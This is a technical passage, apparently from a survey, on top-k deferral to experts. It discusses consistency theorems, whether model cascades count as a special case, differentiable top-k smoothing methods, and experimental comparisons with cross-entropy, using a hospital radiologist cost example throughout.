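Theorem 12, the consistency result for top-k deferral, covers only the first step, because it concerns the additive loss with a fixed k. Montreuil and colleagues write that it also ensures that the sets chosen with a learned k are optimal, but the theorem includes neither the size model nor its loss.

The theorem of Cortes and colleagues covers part of the second step. Once the ranking is frozen, the top-k sets are a fixed collection, and the surrogate has the form the theorem requires. With enough data and a flexible network, the size model will therefore pick nearly the best size for that ranking. But the ranking comes from the additive loss, and the best set of experts may not be among its top-k sets.

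For example, suppose each of the three radiologists now charges 0.05, λ is 1, and the error is 1 if none of the selected radiologists is right.

| Set | Chance that nobody is right | Fees | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| A and B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| A, B and C | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| A and C | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The ranking puts A and B ahead of C, so the size model can choose only among the first three rows. It picks all three radiologists, which avoids the useless pair of A and B, but the hospital still pays for B on every scan. More data does not remove the excess of 0.05.

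One remedy is to treat each possible set of experts, rather than each set size, as a class. Cortes and colleagues' bound would still apply, because its derivation doesn't require one set to contain another. Three radiologists can form seven sets and six can form 63, but twenty can form more than a million. With that many classes, the target shares would also be nearly equal, which makes the best set hard to learn.

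In the algorithms that Montreuil and colleagues list, both steps use the same training set, which can also cause errors. If the ranking network has memorised part of that set, the top-ranked entity will be right more often on those examples than on new ones, and the size model will learn to consult too few entities. Training the size model on held-out examples would avoid this.

### Are model cascades a special case?

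A *model cascade* runs models in a fixed order, usually from cheapest to most expensive, and stops at the first one that is confident enough. Montreuil and colleagues prove that every cascade is a special case of top-k deferral with a learned k.

The proof constructs the scores directly. Suppose a cascade has a small, a medium and a large model and stops after the medium one. The proof gives them scores of 1.67, 1.33 and −0.25, so the top two are the models the cascade ran. The size function returns 2, the number of experts to ask.

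The reverse is false because a ranking can select entities 1 and 3 for one input and entities 1 and 2 for another, and no fixed order can have both pairs as its first two entities.

The claim covers which models the system consults, but not the answer it gives. A cascade returns the answer of the last model it ran. In the construction, the small model comes first and has the highest score, so if it disagrees with the medium model, a vote weighted by softmax share returns the small model's answer, while the cascade would return the medium model's. The system would need a different rule for combining answers to match the cascade.

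The surrogate ranks entities by expected cost, so an accurate large model can come first even if it is expensive. The claim therefore doesn't mean that training would find a cascade, either.

The size model picks k from the input alone, before any expert has answered, whereas a cascade checks each model's confidence before running the next. If the models are deterministic, their confidence is a function of the input, so some size function reproduces the cascade. But a trained size model would have to predict that confidence without running the models. Human experts may read the same scan differently on different days, in which case no function of the scan can reproduce the cascade.

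Deciding after each answer whether to ask another expert can lower the expected loss. Suppose radiologist A doubts exactly the 20% of her readings that are wrong. The hospital asks A about every scan and C only about the ones A doubts, so the average fee is 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.06. A and C are both wrong on 6% of scans, which brings the expected loss to 0.12. Always asking both A and C, the best set chosen in advance, has an expected loss of 0.16.

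## Smoothing the ranking instead of replacing the loss

Smoothing methods remove the jumps in the top-k deferral loss without replacing it with a convex surrogate. The loss is the sum of μ_j × w_j over all entities, where the weight w_j is 1 for a selected entity and 0 for any other. Smoothing lets the weights take any value between 0 and 1 and change gradually with the scores, which gives the loss a slope.

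### Choosing one of two

When k is 1, the weights are usually the softmax of the scores divided by a *temperature* τ. A low temperature pushes the weights towards 0 and 1, and a high one evens them out.

Take a scan that the system's own predictor misreads, at a cost of 1.0, and the junior radiologist reads correctly, at a cost of 0.1. If p is the predictor's share, the smoothed cost is 1.0 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p). Its slope with respect to the predictor's lead over the radiologist is

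slope = (1.0 − 0.1) × p(1 − p) / τ

When τ = 1 and the scores are tied, p(1 − p) is 0.25 and the slope is 0.225. If the predictor leads by 5, p is 0.993 and p(1 − p) is 0.0066. The slope is then only 0.006, about 0.7% of the cost difference, even though the ranking is badly wrong.

At the same scores, the convex cross-entropy surrogate from Montreuil and colleagues has a slope of −0.99 with respect to the radiologist's score. If gradient descent could adjust the two scores directly with a step size of 0.1, it would make them equal in about 30 steps on the surrogate and about 880 on the smoothed cost.

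Changing the temperature only moves the problem. The table gives the slope as a fraction of the cost difference.

| Temperature | Scores tied | Lead of 1 | Lead of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.00009 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.0066 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.039 |

A high temperature strengthens the training signal on scans that the system ranks badly wrong but weakens it on close calls. A network can undo the effect of the temperature by making its scores larger, so the right setting depends on the scale of the scores.

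The smoothed cost is an S-shaped function of the lead, so it isn't convex. It is also a loss that has already come up. For any number of entities,

sum of μ_j × q_j = sum of (M − μ_j) × (1 − q_j) − (N − 2)M

where q_j is entity j's softmax share. The first term on the right is the mean-absolute-error member of the top-k deferral surrogates, and the second doesn't depend on the scores. Smoothing the true loss for k = 1 and replacing it with weighted mean absolute error are therefore the same thing. This also explains why that surrogate fails for k = 2: it smooths the k = 1 loss whatever k the system uses. The non-convex loss that Mao, Mohri and Zhong proposed in 2024 for deferring to one expert is another case of the same smoothing.

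### Weights that add up to k

For larger k, multiplying the softmax shares by k doesn't work, because with k = 2 a share of 0.9 would become a weight of 1.8. The weights must stay between 0 and 1, add up to k and follow the order of the scores.

Xie, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Top-k Operator with Optimal Transport*, treat selection as a shipping problem. Each of n scores sends a load of 1/n to one of two depots, at positions 0 and 1, and the best plan minimizes the total squared distance moved, weighted by load. If the depot at 1 has room for two loads and the scores are 0.4, 0.7, 2.3, 1.9, −0.2, 1.4 and 0.1, the best plan sends 2.3 and 1.9 there. That plan can still jump when two scores swap places, so Xie and colleagues add an entropy penalty of strength ε, which favors splitting loads between the depots. The *Sinkhorn algorithm* solves the new problem by repeatedly rescaling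 the amounts shipped until each score sends its full load and each depot receives its required total.

With only two depots, the solution has a simple form:

w_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_j − θ)/τ))

Here τ is ε/2, and θ is the threshold that makes the weights add up to k.

Xie and colleagues bound the distance between the smooth and hard plans by a multiple of ε divided by the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th scores. The bound is therefore loosest when these two scores are nearly tied, which is also when a small change in either can change which experts are selected.

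*Fast, Differentiable and Sparse Top-k* (Sander, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2023) treats the same selection as an optimisation problem. Among all weights w_j between 0 and 1 that add up to k, the hard selection maximises the sum of s_j × w_j. Subtracting a convex penalty on the weights makes the solution change continuously with the scores s_j. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared weights, each weight is s_j − θ, cut off at 0 and 1, so many weights are exactly 0. The weights have a kink where they reach 0, which the paper removes by replacing the square with a power of 4/3.

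The next table applies both kinds of smoothing to the earlier scan with k = 2 and scores of 0.50, 2.0 and 0.49. At these scores, the true loss is 1.1 and its slope is zero. The entropy version uses τ = 1.

| Entity | Cost | Weight (entropy) | Slope (entropy) | Weight (square) | Slope (square) | Slope (convex surrogate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.505 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
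| Junior radiologist | 0.1 | 0.86 | −0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Senior radiologist | 0.3 | 0.57 | −0.06 | 0.495 | −0.35 | −0.67 |

All three methods raise the senior radiologist's score, but only the convex surrogate lowers the junior's. The square version reacts most strongly near the tie, but it has flat stretches again. If the senior radiologist trailed the predictor by 1 or more, her weight and the slope would both be exactly 0.

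### Noise and straight-through gradients

Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, add random noise to the scores, make the hard selection and average the result over many draws. An entity's weight is the probability that it lands in the top k. The weights add up to k because every draw selects k entities. The size of the noise acts as the temperature. When k is 1 and the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, the average is exactly the softmax.

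Computing the gradient of this average doesn't require differentiating the selection. With Gaussian noise, the estimate that Suh and colleagues use for a step function also works here, with the step replaced by the selection from each noise draw.

Gaussian noise shrinks the slope even further, because large noise values are rarer. With noise of size 1 and a lead of 5, the slope is 0.05% of the cost difference, compared with 0.7% for the softmax. The trailing entity comes out ahead in only about one draw in 5,000, so an average over ten draws would nearly always miss it.

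With the *straight-through gradient*, the system computes the loss from the real selection, with weights of 0 and 1, but computes the gradient as if the soft weights had produced that loss. For the top-k deferral loss, this leaves training unchanged, because the slope with respect to each weight is that entity's cost whether the weights are hard or soft. In the table, the entropy version would show a loss of 1.1 instead of 0.83, with the same slopes.

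The shortcut does matter when the loss depends on how the selected entities combine, as with the error of a vote. The update is then generally not the gradient of either the hard loss or the smoothed one. A cruder version skips the soft weights and treats the selection as if it equalled the scores, so the gradient for each score is that entity's cost, whatever the current ranking.

### Where the minimum lies

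Smoothing distorts the value of the loss, but it doesn't change which decisions are best if the model can produce any scores. If the weights add up to exactly k and never reverse the order of the scores, the expected smoothed cost approaches its minimum only as the weight concentrates on the k entities with the lowest expected costs.

A short calculation gives a guarantee for any fixed k:

true excess ≤ (the larger of k + 1 and N − k + 1) × smoothed excess

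An entity that the system wrongly selects has a weight of at least 1/(N − k + 1), and one that it wrongly leaves out has a weight at least 1/(k + 1) below full weight. Each mistake therefore adds at least a fixed fraction of its true cost to the smoothed loss. For k = 1, the resulting bound on the true loss has a factor of N, as in the sound bound for mean absolute error. Unlike the bound for cross-entropy, it has no square root.

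The weights must add up to exactly k. *Differentiable Fast Top-K Selection for Large-Scale Recommendation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) saves time by placing the threshold halfway between the k-th and (k+1)-th scores, so the total only approximates k. This is safe in that system, which trains the weights against a list of known right answers, but it wouldn't be safe for a sum of costs. In the hospital example, the expected costs of radiologists A and C, the predictor and radiologist B were 0.22, 0.27, 0.30 and 0.35, so the best pair costs 0.49. If A, C and the predictor tie and B scores far below them, the shortcut gives each of the three a weight of one half, for a smoothed cost of 0.395. Minimising the smoothed cost would therefore favour a three-way tie over the right ranking.

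Smoothing has an advantage when the model is limited. In the earlier example with three labels and one measurement, some linear model makes no top-2 errors, but minimizing cross-entropy doesn't find it. Multiplying that model's weights by a large enough number brings the smoothed top-2 error as close to zero as we like, so the smoothed loss approaches its minimum with a model that makes no top-2 errors.

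Gradient descent may not find the right ranking, however. Starting from weights of zero, its first step on the smoothed error moves the three weights in the ratio 0.1 : 0.8 : −0.9, which gives the same wrong ranking as cross-entropy. The hardness results for linear classifiers also cover smoothed losses.

### Smoothed losses against cross-entropy, 2018 to 2022

The main comparisons come from top-k classification. Each of the three papers below smooths the ranking inside another loss whose slope stays large when the answer is wrong, instead of minimising the smoothed error alone.

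Berrada, Zisserman and Kumar (2018), in *Smooth Loss Functions for Deep Top-k Classification*, smoothed the non-convex top-k hinge from 2015. They rewrote it with maxima over all sets of k labels and replaced each maximum with a smooth approximation, which requires summing over those sets. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so k = 5 gives about 8 trillion sets, but an algorithm based on multiplying polynomials computes the sums in time proportional to k times the number of labels. Their network trained well on CIFAR-100 only when the temperature, which controls the amount of smoothing, was 0.01 or more.

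*Stochastic smoothing of the top-K calibrated hinge loss for deep imbalanced classification* (Garcin, Servajean and colleagues, 2022) starts from the calibrated hinge of Yang and Koyejo, which had worked perfectly on 68 identical inputs. A deep network trained with this loss on CIFAR-100 reached a top-5 accuracy of only 19.4%, because gradient descent could not minimize the loss well even though it was proven to be calibrated. Adding Gaussian noise of size 0.1 to the scores when computing the loss raised the accuracy to 94.5%. Noise of size 0.001 was too small (11.4%), but every size tested from 0.01 to 100 gave more than 93%.

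Garcin and colleagues attribute the failure to the gradient of the (k+1)-th highest score, which is non-zero for only one label. Adding noise to the scores spreads the gradient among the labels that score close to that position. For example, with k = 1 and scores of 2.4, 2.6, 2.3 and 0.5, the first label ranks second and gets the whole gradient. If three draws of noise put the second, first and third labels in second place, each gets a third of it. Berrada and colleagues had concluded that training requires gradients that reach most labels, but Garcin and colleagues succeeded with gradients that had about 4 non-zero entries out of 100.

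*Differentiable Top-k Classification Learning* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) uses differentiable sorting methods, which estimate the probability that each label holds each rank. The true label's probabilities for the first k ranks add up to its chance of being in the set, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that chance. With two entities, taking the logarithm changes the slope from p(1 − p) to 1 − p, where p is now the share of the right option, so the slope no longer vanishes when the system is wrong.

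| Experiment | Top-5 accuracy, cross-entropy | Top-5 accuracy, smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Berrada and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| The same, with 40% of training labels redrawn | 83.0% | 87.4% |
| Berrada and colleagues, ImageNet, all training images | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| The same, with 5% of the images | 58.3% | 60.4% |
| Garcin and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| The same, with 40% of training labels redrawn | 83.6% | 87.8% |
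| Petersen and colleagues, CIFAR-100, mixed k | 85.3% | 86.7% |
| Petersen and colleagues, ImageNet with 10,450 labels, mixed k | 69.6% | 70.9% |

The smoothed losses clearly outperform cross-entropy when data is scarce or the labels are noisy, but only slightly when data is plentiful and clean. This fits the theory, since cross-entropy is calibrated for every k but needs enough data to learn the probabilities. The noise experiments also favour the smoothed losses by design. The researchers redrew each label from a group of five similar ones, such as "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman", so a classifier that predicts all five still gets a perfect top-5 score.

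On a set of plant photographs with many rare species, Garcin and colleagues' basic loss reached a top-5 accuracy, averaged over species, of 66.4%, compared with 68.7% for cross-entropy. Requiring larger margins for rare species raised their loss's accuracy to 73.2%, but a version of cross-entropy with uneven margins reached 71.9%, so most of the gain came from the margins.

Petersen and colleagues also show the drawbacks of training for a single k. Training on k = 5 alone with the most stable sorting method raised top-5 accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 85.3% to 87.0%, but lowered top-1 accuracy from 61.3% to 55.6%. Such a loss does not reward putting the right label first. With the sorting method SoftSort, training on k = 5 alone left the network no better than random guessing. Mixing k from 1 to 5 fixed both problems, but when training from scratch, Petersen and colleagues used ordinary cross-entropy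 for the k = 1 part because it behaved more consistently.

### Recommender systems since 2025

Much recent work on smoothed top-k losses concerns recommender systems, which show a user a handful of items out of thousands or millions. Zhu and colleagues compared six smoothing methods on a public benchmark, keeping the rest of the system unchanged. Their own method recovered 40.4% of the target items, the next best 39.9% and the worst 24.7%. They ran each method with a single random seed, so the narrow lead could be chance. In a 15-day test on a live advertising system, their method raised revenue by 0.57% over an older sorting method with the same training data. Their method was also faster, and when it trained on enough extra data to use the same computing time, the gain was 1.77%. That speed would matter little in deferral, where a system ranks perhaps ten entities.

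In *Breaking the Top-K Barrier*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) combine the two routes. They multiply each relevant item's term in the softmax loss by a smooth weight that grows as the item's score rises past an estimate of the K-th highest score. They measured ranking quality by normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top K items. On the Health dataset, with a simple model that scores items by multiplying user and item vectors, quality at K = 5 rose from 0.092 with the plain softmax loss to 0.108. At K = 100 the improvement was smaller, from 0.192 to 0.204.

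The softmax loss is already consistent for this kind of measure, so the improvement presumably comes from how a limited model uses its capacity. Matching K exactly mattered little, as training for K = 50 and testing at K = 5 still gave 0.106. Most of the benefit came from giving more weight to the top of the list, which suggests that a deferral system might gain from a similar weighting without training a separate model for every k.

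One can also smooth the ranks themselves. *Metric-agnostic Learning-to-Rank via Boosting and Rank Approximation* (2026) minimises the squared difference between soft ranks and the correct ranks.

A use closer to deferral is the *mixture-of-experts* network, which contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of the input to k of them. Sander and colleagues replaced the hard router in an image network with their smooth one and got better results. Exact zeros matter here because otherwise every expert would have to process every piece. These experts train together with the router, whereas the radiologists and language models in a deferral system are fixed.

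### Losses that depend on the whole set

Smoothing is most attractive where no additive surrogate applies. In the earlier example, radiologists A and B always fail together, so pairing them gives an expected loss of 0.30, while either pair that includes C gives 0.16. The convex surrogate nevertheless ranks C last, so it selects A and B.

The system can draw a pair at random, with probability proportional to e raised to the sum of the pair's scores. If all scores are equal, each pair has a probability of one third and the expected loss is 0.207. The slope of this loss is −0.031 with respect to C's score and 0.016 with respect to each of the others, so gradient descent raises C's score and lowers A's and B's. Each draw is an actual pair, so the loss can be any quantity computed from the pair's answers, including the error of a vote. The radiologists' answers are already on record, so extra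 draws require only arithmetic.

*Differentiable Knapsack and Top-k Operators via Dynamic Programming* (2026) extends the idea to budgets. Its method builds the best set one item at a time, taking the maximum of the values of including and skipping each item, and replaces that maximum with a smooth version. Because items can have different weights and their total is capped, a hospital could limit the fees per scan instead of the number of radiologists.

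The smoothed losses are not convex, and their slopes still fade when the scores are far apart in the wrong order. A sensible procedure is to train with the convex surrogate first and then fine-tune with a smoothed version of the true loss. Petersen and colleagues did something similar for classification, retraining only the last layer of ImageNet networks that already worked well. Top-5 accuracy on the 1,000-label version rose from 97.8% to between 97.9% and 98.0%.
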